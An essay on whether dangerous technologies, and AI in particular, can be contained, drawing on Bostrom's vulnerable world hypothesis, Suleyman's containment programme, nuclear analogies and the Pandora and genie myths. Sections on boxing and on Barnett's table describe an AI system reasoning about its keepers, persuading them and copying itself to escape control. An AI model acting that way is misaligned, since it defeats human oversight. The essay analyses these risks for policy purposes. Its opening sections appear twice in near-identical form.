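# Can dangerous technologies and information be contained? The limits of containment for AI

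## What containment means, and what boxes, walls and Pandora's jar assume

Containment means trying to keep a technology, a piece of information or an agent within a limit that someone controls. Governments guard enriched uranium and classify weapon designs. Laboratories handle dangerous germs behind airlocks, and security researchers open suspicious software on machines with no internet connection. People who fear artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether similar measures can work for AI systems. Some want companies and governments to restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities. Others expect those capabilities to spread regardless and would rather work on defences. Others think that no box will hold a machine far more capable than its keepers, so nobody should build such a machine.

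Part of the trouble is that one word covers three different jobs.

Nonproliferation means preventing more people, companies or states from getting a dangerous capability. The term comes from the effort to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The opponents are outsiders who want the capability, which has no wishes of its own. Nonproliferation can fail by degrees, since nine holders are worse than eight but much better than ninety.

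Boxing means isolating an AI system so that it can affect the world only through narrow, monitored channels. Here the possible opponent is inside the barrier and may be able to reason about the people containing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. If a single escape could lead there, a box that works 99 times out of 100 may still be inadequate.

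Containing something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm, is different again, because it can spread without anyone wanting it to. A small leak may die out or reach every continent, depending on how many new copies each copy produces.

Containing a single AI model could involve all three jobs at once. Thieves may want to steal the model's file. The running system may look for ways around its limits, and if it got out, it might copy itself onto other machines. A measure that helps with one job can be useless for another. Armed guards at a data centre can stop a burglar, but not a program with an internet connection.

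### What there is to contain in an AI model

Modern AI models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, set by a number called a weight. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Further rounds of training then prepare the model for use. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for openly released models, puts them at the centre of the debate about openness.

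Running a trained model is called inference. A computer feeds the user's question through the finished network, which produces an answer without changing the weights. Running a single copy takes a tiny fraction of the chips that training took, although newer "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more computing power per answer than earlier systems.

Training an advanced AI model is slow, expensive and hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that is easy to copy. Anyone who has the file and enough chips to run it has the model's capabilities without repeating the training.

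Most of the leading companies keep the weights to themselves. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, and the company can monitor requests, refuse some of them, or close an account. Other developers publish the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) strictly defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model works on), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Looser definitions are common. *Beyond the Binary* argues against treating release as a yes-or-no choice and proposes tiers that depend on how much safety a developer has demonstrated.

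Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. Users can remove safeguards more easily than they could with a hosted model, retrain the model, and run it where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that developers judge an open-weight model by the harm it could do after someone has maliciously retrained it. It also identifies careful selection of the training data as the best current way to keep a model harmless under such tampering. Developers must therefore exercise almost all their control before release, by limiting what the model learns. The document also puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

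Part of a model's ability can spread even when its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to make another model highly capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier (the most capable models at a given time). This limit does little for nonproliferation, since the followers only want to catch up.

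### Suleyman's definition and Kennan's

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, made containment the central idea of *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. The book defines it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". This is broader than any of the three jobs. A billion people could carry a technology and it would still count as contained, provided that somebody could monitor it, limit it and, if necessary, turn it off. The opposite condition, which the book calls the containment problem, is technology's tendency to spread in waves and have effects that nobody can predict or control. The book treats the possibility of containment as an open question. Its first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible".

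Suleyman sometimes applies a stricter standard. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he concedes that nuclear weapons look like an exception to the rule that technologies spread, but concludes that nobody has ever truly contained them. He cites the thousands of warheads still in service, the states that keep trying to build their own, and a long series of accidents and close calls. But an accident with an American warhead is a failure of safety, and it wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know how many states have the bomb. I suspect that a fair amount of the disagreement over whether containment "works" arises because people judge the same record against different goals.

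## What containment means, and what boxes, walls and Pandora's jar assume

Containment means trying to keep a technology, a piece of information or an agent within a limit that someone controls. Governments guard enriched uranium and classify weapon designs. Laboratories handle dangerous germs behind airlocks, and security researchers open suspicious software on machines with no internet connection. People who fear artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether similar measures can work for AI systems. Some want companies and governments to restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities. Others expect those capabilities to spread whatever anyone does, and would rather work on defences. Still others think nobody should build a machine far more capable than its keepers, because no box will hold it.

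Part of the trouble is that one word covers three different jobs.

Nonproliferation means preventing more people, companies or states from getting a dangerous capability. The term comes from the effort to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The opponents are outsiders who want the capability, which has no wishes of its own. Failure is a matter of degree, since nine holders are worse than eight but much better than ninety.

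Boxing means isolating an AI system so that it can affect the world only through narrow, monitored channels. Here the possible opponent is inside the barrier, and it may be able to reason about the people containing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. If a single escape could lead to loss of control, a box that holds 99 times out of 100 may still be inadequate.

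Containing something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm, is different again, because it can spread without anyone wanting it to. A small leak may die out or reach every continent, depending on how many new copies each copy produces.

Containing a single AI model could involve all three jobs at once. Thieves may try to steal the model file. The running system may try to get around its limits, and if it escaped, it might copy itself onto other machines. A measure that helps with one job can be useless for another. Armed guards at a data centre can stop a burglar, but they can't stop a program from escaping over the internet.

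### What there is to contain in an AI model

Modern AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Further rounds of training then prepare the model for use. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for openly released models, puts them at the centre of the debate about openness.

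Running the trained model is called inference. A computer feeds a user's question through the network and produces an answer, without changing the weights. Running a single copy takes a tiny fraction of the chips that training took, although newer "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more computing power per answer than earlier ones did.

Training an AI model is slow, expensive and hard to hide, but the result is a file that anyone can copy cheaply. Whoever has the file and enough chips to run it has the model's capability without repeating the training.

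Some developers keep the weights to themselves. Their customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, and the company can monitor requests, refuse some of them, or close an account. Other developers publish the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) strictly defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model works on), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. In looser everyday usage, a model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* argues against treating release as a yes-or-no choice and proposes tiers of openness that depend on how much safety a developer has demonstrated.

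Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. Users can remove safeguards more easily than they could with a hosted model, retrain the model, and run it where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case assessments of the harm an open-weight model could do after malicious retraining. It also names careful selection of the training data as the best current way to keep a model harmless under such tampering. The developer must therefore exercise control almost entirely before release, by limiting what the model learns. The same document puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

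Some of a closed model's ability can spread even if its weights never leak. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to produce a highly capable student. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier (the most capable models at a given time). This limit does little for nonproliferation, since the developers who are behind only want to catch up.

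### Suleyman's definition and Kennan's

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and the writer Michael Bhaskar make containment the central idea of *The Coming Wave* (2023). They define it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". This definition is wider than any of the three jobs. A technology used by a billion people could still count as contained, provided that somebody can monitor it, limit it and, if necessary, turn it off. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not claim that this ability already exists. Their first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and their thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible".

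Suleyman does not always apply such a generous standard. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he concedes that nuclear weapons look like an exception to the rule that technologies spread. But he concludes that nobody has ever truly contained them, citing the thousands of warheads still in service, the new states that keep trying to build their own, and a long series of accidents and close calls. An accident with a warhead is a failure of safety, though, and would not matter to someone who only wanted to know how many states have the bomb. A fair amount of the disagreement over whether containment "works" probably arises because people judge the same record by different goals.

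Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, also warns against taking "containment" literally. He prefers to speak of guardrails at many levels, technical, social and legal, rather than "a kind of magic box" for sealing a technology away, which he calls tempting to imagine. He allows an exception for rogue malware and dangerous pathogens, which might need such a box. Both copy themselves, so a guardrail that stops most copies may not be enough.

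The political sense of the word is older. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), published in *Foreign Affairs* under the name "X", the American diplomat George Kennan called for a US policy of "patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He asked what would happen inside Russia if the West held Soviet power in check for ten to fifteen years, and thought the strain would eventually lead to its break-up or gradual mellowing.

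Suleyman borrows the breadth of Kennan's containment policy, but he says he uses the word to mean a balance between people and their tools instead of between rival powers. Kennan expected the Soviet Union to weaken with time, whereas a technology, by Suleyman's account, gets cheaper and easier to use, so holding it back helps only through what people manage to do in the meantime.

### Pandora's jar

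The most familiar picture of failed containment comes from Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC. Men lived free of toil and sickness until Prometheus, whose name means "forethought", tricked the gods for the benefit of mankind. In revenge, Zeus had the smith god Hephaestus shape a young woman out of earth and water. Other gods gave her finery, a voice and a deceitful nature, and they called her Pandora, "all-gift". Hermes delivered her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus, whose name means "afterthought". Prometheus had told him never to accept a present from Zeus, but Epimetheus took her and understood only afterwards. Emanuele Pezzani notes that in the Greek, the verb for "he understood" comes at the very end of its line.

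Pandora took the lid off a great jar, and diseases and other miseries scattered over the earth. Only Hope stayed under the rim, because the lid stopped her, as Zeus wished.

In Hesiod's version of the myth, Pandora opens a *pithos*, a storage jar five or six feet high. Oxford University Press' *Can interpretations of the Pandora myth tell us something about ourselves?* (2021) traces the box to Erasmus of Rotterdam, who wrote *pyxis*, "box", when he retold the myth in Latin in 1508. The essay adds that Pandora cannot have carried the jar with her, that Hesiod never explains where it came from, and that he leaves her motive open. His verb can mean that she planned the miseries or merely that she caused them. Later readers added the idea that she could not resist her curiosity.

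Anyone who calls a technology a Pandora's box assumes that one container holds dangers that already exist, that one person controls the lid, and that everything inside escapes at once and can't be recovered. This describes the position of a developer about to publish a model's weights fairly well, because publication is a single act that can't be undone. It is a poor description of how the capability arose, because people build dangerous AI models rather than finding them complete. They often do so in several places within months of one another, and then one developer's restraint does little to contain the capability.

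The proverb also leaves out parts of Hesiod's story that fit the containment debate better. Prometheus warned his brother Epimetheus not to accept the gift. Epimetheus made the decision that mattered when he accepted it, before Pandora opened the jar. People who say that nobody should build certain machines in the first place are making a similar point. The lid also came down again before everything had escaped.

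In a rival version of the tale, from the fables of Babrius, Zeus fills a jar with everything good and leaves it with a human being. The curious human opens it, the good things fly away to the gods, and only Hope remains. An Oxford University Press essay points out that a jar can keep its contents away from people or keep them available to people. Hesiod mixes the two ideas, because Hope makes sense as a comfort only in a jar of blessings. People who argue about AI models also have trouble telling which kind of jar they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release the weights, and that keeping others closed might hinder open science or concentrate power.

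### The genie in the bottle

The genie comes from a different literary source, *The Thousand and One Nights*. In Edward William Lane's translation, which the magazine Hivemind reprints as *The Story of the Fisherman*, a poor fisherman nets a brass bottle with a lead stopper that bears the seal of Solomon. He picks out the lead with a knife, and smoke pours out and thickens into an enormous spirit, which says it will kill him. The spirit explains that during its first century in the sea it vowed to make its rescuer rich. Later it promised the treasures of the earth, then three wishes. Nobody came, and in its rage it swore to kill whoever let it out.

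In the tale of the fisherman, the genie goes back into the bottle, although people cite it to say that there is no return. The fisherman says he cannot believe that so large a creature ever fitted into so small a bottle. The genie climbs back in to prove that it did, and he puts the stopper back. The genie then offers him benefits if he will open the bottle, and he calls it a liar.

This is a better picture of boxing than Pandora's jar because the spirit, unlike the diseases, pleads with its keeper, who may be the weakest part of the container. The ending is less reliable as comfort, because the fisherman wins by being cleverer than the spirit and because there is only one spirit. If it could have left a copy of itself on the beach, tricking it back inside would have achieved nothing.

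Some metaphors for AI use a genie that grants wishes. When *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from members of the public, one respondent offered the genie in the bottle from Aladdin. In *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier compares capable AI systems to genies that fulfil a request in a way the requester regrets, since nobody can list every restriction that a request leaves unspoken. Someone who asks for coffee, for example, does not expect a plantation or a cup torn from a stranger's hand. This kind of genie is dangerous even while it obeys, so confining it more securely does not solve the problem.

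The claim that the genie will not go back in the bottle has been used mostly in arguments about nuclear weapons, where opponents of disarmament use it to end the discussion. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Ward Wilson calls it perfectly true and completely irrelevant. Nobody disinvents any technology, he says, yet technologies disappear all the time, because something better comes along or because people see that they were foolish to begin with. The penny-farthing, for example, disappeared without anyone having to suppress it. Wilson also thinks the comparison is too flattering to nuclear weapons, because it makes them seem magical and no one would give up magic.

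Wilson's point about disuse is sound, and the proverb does obscure it. But to apply it to nuclear weapons, he must also claim that they are clumsy and not very useful, which their owners dispute. Hardly anyone would make that claim about AI.

### The wall and the sealed box

The image of a wall assumes an inside and an outside, a fixed line between them, and pressure from one direction. It shows, above all, that holding the line takes constant upkeep and that a guard has to know where the holes are. Those ideas cover most of what one needs to understand to protect a file of model weights from thieves.

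Kennan wanted containment to move with the threat, unlike a wall. He described Soviet policy as a fluid stream that tries to fill "every nook and cranny available to it", and he wanted the West to apply counter-force wherever the pressure shifted. His article mentions walls when it describes how Soviet officials saw their country, as under siege with the enemy beyond the walls. He wrote that they had to defend this idea because without it they would have been superfluous. Other people whose jobs depend on a barrier may have the same motive to insist that there is a threat.

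The serious fault in picturing secrecy or export controls as a wall is that people look for what might get through it and tend not to ask who outside is already working on the same thing. Another laboratory can have the same idea and succeed even if nothing gets through the wall.

A sealed box implies stricter containment than a wall, since nothing goes in or out. Nobody would pay to build an AI system like that, because people want answers from it. Every real box therefore has channels, and the practical questions are how many there are, how much information they can carry, and who is watching them. Calling the box "sealed" discourages people from asking these questions. It also makes them forget that users carry things out with everyone's consent, as when an engineer takes a program written by an isolated model and runs it somewhere else.

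The walls of the box are hard even to locate for AI systems now in use. Schneier points out that these systems browse the internet, answer emails, trade stocks and control physical equipment. The boundary of such a system is a set of permissions, and he doubts that anyone can write those permissions without gaps.

### "Keep it shut" and "too late"

In 2017 a group of technology leaders warned against AI weapons: "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." The World Economic Forum's essay on the myth, *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI*, quotes them with approval. In June 2026 Schneier wrote that we have opened the AI Pandora's box and now have to "make the best of it". The two statements agree on almost everything, including that the box opens at a single moment and is hard to close again. They differ on when it opens, which we can't work out from the metaphor.

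The same essay divides people into Prometheans, who look ahead and worry, and Epimetheans, who are dazzled by short-term gains. It places several well-known AI optimists among the Epimetheans, and adds that Hope in antiquity usually stood for wishful thinking. The mythology is good, but the labels prejudge the argument, because someone who expects restriction to fail and prepares for that is also exercising foresight.

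Schneier's own evidence does not fit the jar metaphor well. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and gave it only to selected organisations, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A company in Prague then reproduced the few cybersecurity results that outsiders could check, using a much smaller and cheaper model inside a more sophisticated harness, the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. Nothing had escaped from Anthropic, but knowing that such results were possible was enough to set others to work.

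Schneier infers from cases like this that other leading models are no more than a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year, so a ban would bring a short delay at best. This argument depends on how quickly other models catch up. If the gap were ten years, the same reasoning would favour the ban. The image of Pandora's jar can't represent that difference, because the jar is either open or shut.

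The image of Pandora's jar also leaves out what people do while they wait. In Hesiod's story, keeping the lid on for another six months would have helped nobody, because the diseases would have been just as deadly afterwards. But the organisations with early access to Mythos used their months of early access to find and patch flaws in their own software.

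## The view that dangerous technology must be contained

People who put containment first mostly have in mind dangers like the nuclear bomb, where attack is easier than defence and one successful attack does enormous damage. Early access to Mythos was useful because people can patch software, but no similar fix would protect a city from a nuclear bomb.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. People can't put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one, continued research will eventually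 draw it.

Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

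In this version of history, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret. But he can't persuade many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces the US government anyway, and it closes every university physics department. The physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Some of those would tell a colleague to show that they knew. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently.

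The government could instead restrict the materials by banning glass and seizing batteries, but old glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under constant police raids, and the authorities might summarily execute anyone caught with forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

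Szilard could not have known on his walk whether nuclear bombs would be easy or hard to build. Physics happened to make them hard, and that has helped nonproliferation ever since.

### The conditions for disaster

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

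- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

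Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

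A discovery could cause devastation in several ways. One is the "easy nukes" scenario, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would want to destroy civilisation, can manage it. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage one success does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single small nuclear device, most cities might well survive. If the same team could release a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

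Other discoveries would be dangerous in the hands of people with ordinary motives. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, both Cold War superpowers would have had a strong reason to strike first. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, everyday driving and heating could together have caused a catastrophe.

A discovery might also destroy its makers by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks we may be lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than in theirs.

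### Why Bostrom ends up with surveillance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and thinks that two of them offer only limited help.

One option is to restrict technological development. He thinks stopping all of it would itself be a catastrophe, but that selective restraint makes sense. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly justify making bombs easier to build. Even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, it helps to develop defences before the weapons they counter. But these measures are not enough if defence stays much harder than attack.

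Another option is to change people's motives. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy the world might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people there would have to be before a new weapon devastated civilisation. It might be one, or hundreds, or many thousands, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving their number therefore makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the reduced total and the original one. That range spans a factor of two, which is about 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. If the uncertainty spans three factors of ten, the risk falls by about 10 per cent, and if it spans six, by about 5.

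That leaves policing that can stop almost any individual, and global governance that can stop any state. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", a serious argument despite its presumably ironic names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs watch the officers for abuse. At about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

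Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a surveillance system if they waited until a black ball appeared. Such a system takes years to build, while a blogger could explain in an afternoon how to misuse a laboratory's newly published result. He therefore considers having governments build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designs that would work only with the permission of several independent parties.

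Bostrom concludes only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. In practice, he might start with measures narrower than the Panopticon, such as background checks in some biological laboratories or limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

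In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should also look for unfamiliar harms. The objection is good, and Bostrom's own definitions strengthen it. Bostrom counts institutions and ideologies as technologies, so a world government with total surveillance could itself be a black ball. He concedes that if a harmful ideology captured such a government, political progress might end permanently.

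### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar also fear cheap mass destruction, but they consider total surveillance a disaster to avoid as well, alongside the catastrophe that results from letting dangerous technologies spread freely. They don't think abandoning the technologies would work, because states and companies won't give up so much power and stagnant societies tend to collapse. They therefore seek a "narrow path" between openness and closure, and insist that containment must be possible even though it does not look possible to them.

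Part of the book's case for containment concerns unintended effects rather than malice. Rowe (2025), in *From the Page*, reprints a passage from the book with examples of inventors who lost control of what they had made. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified that most customers wanted music. The makers of refrigerators damaged the ozone layer without intending to. If nobody can foresee such effects, society needs some way to limit a technology, or shut it down, after it is in use.

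Suleyman and Bhaskar propose ten steps towards containment, which begin with computer code and DNA and widen to treaties and public opinion. They start with much more research on technical safety, on the scale of the Apollo programme, and audits to check that safety measures work. The next step is to use choke points, the few places in the supply chain, such as advanced chip manufacturing, where governments can slow development and gain time.

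The next layers concern the people who build the technology. Critics should learn to build it themselves, and companies should combine profit with a social purpose. Governments should develop their own technology, set standards and regulate. Suleyman wants governments to license powerful AI systems, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). Countries should negotiate an equivalent of the nuclear treaties. Engineers should share their failures openly, and popular movements should put pressure on everybody else. The tenth step is to make the other nine work together.

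Suleyman says the aim is for people to stay in control of the changes and be able, "at the limit", to say no. He doesn't expect any one measure to be enough.

Layers of safeguards have an advantage over a single safeguard, since a mistake in one layer may not matter if another catches it. But they add much protection only if they fail for different reasons. A company that publishes a model's weights, for example, gives up its usage rules, monitoring and account bans all at once.

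### Is the programme realistic?

Reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could carry out the ten steps in Suleyman and Bhaskar's book. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* called the steps "generally sensible". Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, called most of them "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the cost and bureaucracy. He also thought the book overstated the threat.

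Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs object in more detail in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). They find "something deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the proposals. They think an international programme for AI safety would have more in common with ending poverty than with landing on the moon. The moon landing was hard, but people could agree on what success meant and one agency could organise the work. They also object that the book's "we" sometimes means AI researchers, sometimes the West and sometimes all of humanity. Suleyman admits that no such "we" exists and proposes to build one. Mitcham and Fuchs are more positive about regulation and treaties, where European and American lawmakers have made a start, but they doubt that either the European Union or the United States could lead the world.

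Suleyman had conceded much of this before these reviews appeared. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 interview, he recalled someone comparing limits on the open release of future models to trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands. He called this "a very good rebuttal" and said that limiting release would be "insanely hard", but that people still had to discuss it. He also acknowledged a conflict of interest, because such limits would help well-funded companies like his own. He did not want to restrict the models then available, and thought that Meta's release of Llama 2 had added no material risk of catastrophe.

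In his book, Suleyman answers doubters by describing a seminar at which a professor warned that one person with a benchtop DNA synthesiser might be able to kill a billion people. The audience squirmed, insisted that there must be some effective control, and went out to dinner. Suleyman calls this reaction "pessimism aversion", the tendency to look away from conclusions that are too dark.

Suleyman may be right about the seminar, but this doesn't answer Mitcham and Fuchs, who take the danger seriously but doubt his remedy. They wonder whether his faith in his own programme is itself a case of pessimism aversion. Without that answer, he can argue only that containment must be possible because the alternatives are so bad, which is a good reason to try it but not evidence that it will work.

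Suleyman has since become more worried about AI systems themselves. In 2023 he expected people to misuse AI within a few years, but thought out-of-control systems were perhaps a decade away. In a later essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he argues that people will have to contain a self-improving superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) "constantly, in perpetuity". He adds that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to guarantee safety. According to LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman warns industry against rushing AI development*, in January 2026 he urged the industry to put containment ahead of full alignment (getting AI systems to act consistently in humanity's interests).

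### Treating AI like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a narrower programme to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their programme has three kinds of control, each modelled on an existing one.

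Compute security means knowing where the most advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers, much as governments track fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Officials would monitor shipments and keep inventories, and the chips could report their location. Information security means guarding model weights like other sensitive information. The third control, called AI security, consists of safeguards that detect and block malicious use. It is modeled on how DNA synthesis companies screen orders and refuse those for known pathogens.

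The three controls work well together for a closed model. Terrorists who wanted to misuse the model would have to get past the safeguards on the hosted version, or steal the weights and find chips to run them on. Once the weights are public, only the control of chips remains. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that open-weight AI raises the risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect nonproliferation to restrain the great powers. For those states they propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI states are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate and put data centres far from cities.

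So the strongest states may keep building advanced AI, as long as none of them tries to get decisively ahead. Bostrom's account of the Cold War gives a reason to worry about this, because it shows how badly states can handle a danger they all recognise. The superpowers could have cut the nuclear risk substantially by giving up most of their warheads, but they lived with it for decades and managed only limited disarmament.

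### Barnett's case for acting before training

Chips differ from uranium in one important way. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, but an AI model can be copied without another training run. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute emphasizes this difference in *The Closing Window* (2026).

To prevent training, governments have to watch a fairly small number of very large data centres. To stop people from running an existing model, they would have to find every small cluster of chips that could hold it. They could not rely on deletion either, because a state cannot prove to its rivals that it has destroyed every copy. Barnett concludes that governments should stop a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone trains it.

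He defines a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, could substantially help to develop a model that would, or could be modified to do either. A model could therefore qualify just by being very good at AI research.

Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI development if they decided they had to, but he does not argue that they should halt it today. He has in mind a regime based on a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues.

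1. States prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation.
2. They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
3. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training or tampering with the controls.
4. Officials track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
5. States restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on general AI capabilities or on training one model across many separate sites.
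6. Each state lets the others verify all this.

People could keep using existing models, which would limit the economic and political burden. Barnett's case for allowing this depends on his assumption that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. He also notes that companies are racing to automate AI research, and a model that did this well enough would be catastrophically dangerous by his definition. Governments would then have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, and the regime would lose much of its appeal.

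Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take the option of restraint away, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators evade chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; states fail to deter or punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
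| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep needing less computation; new methods or longer running times make training limits ineffective; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights get out; a model that can survive and copy itself without human help gets out |

Some of Barnett's judgements here are debatable. For example, he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Still, the pattern makes sense, because governments can change a policy or sign a treaty they once refused, but they can't make people forget an algorithm.

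His table also shows which developments can cause others. Eight of the fifteen can lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model, and he rates six of those eight as reversible or only difficult to reverse. So a reversible failure can still be dangerous if it lasts long enough. For example, two governments might refuse inspections for a few years and then change their minds, but by then one of them might have trained such a model.

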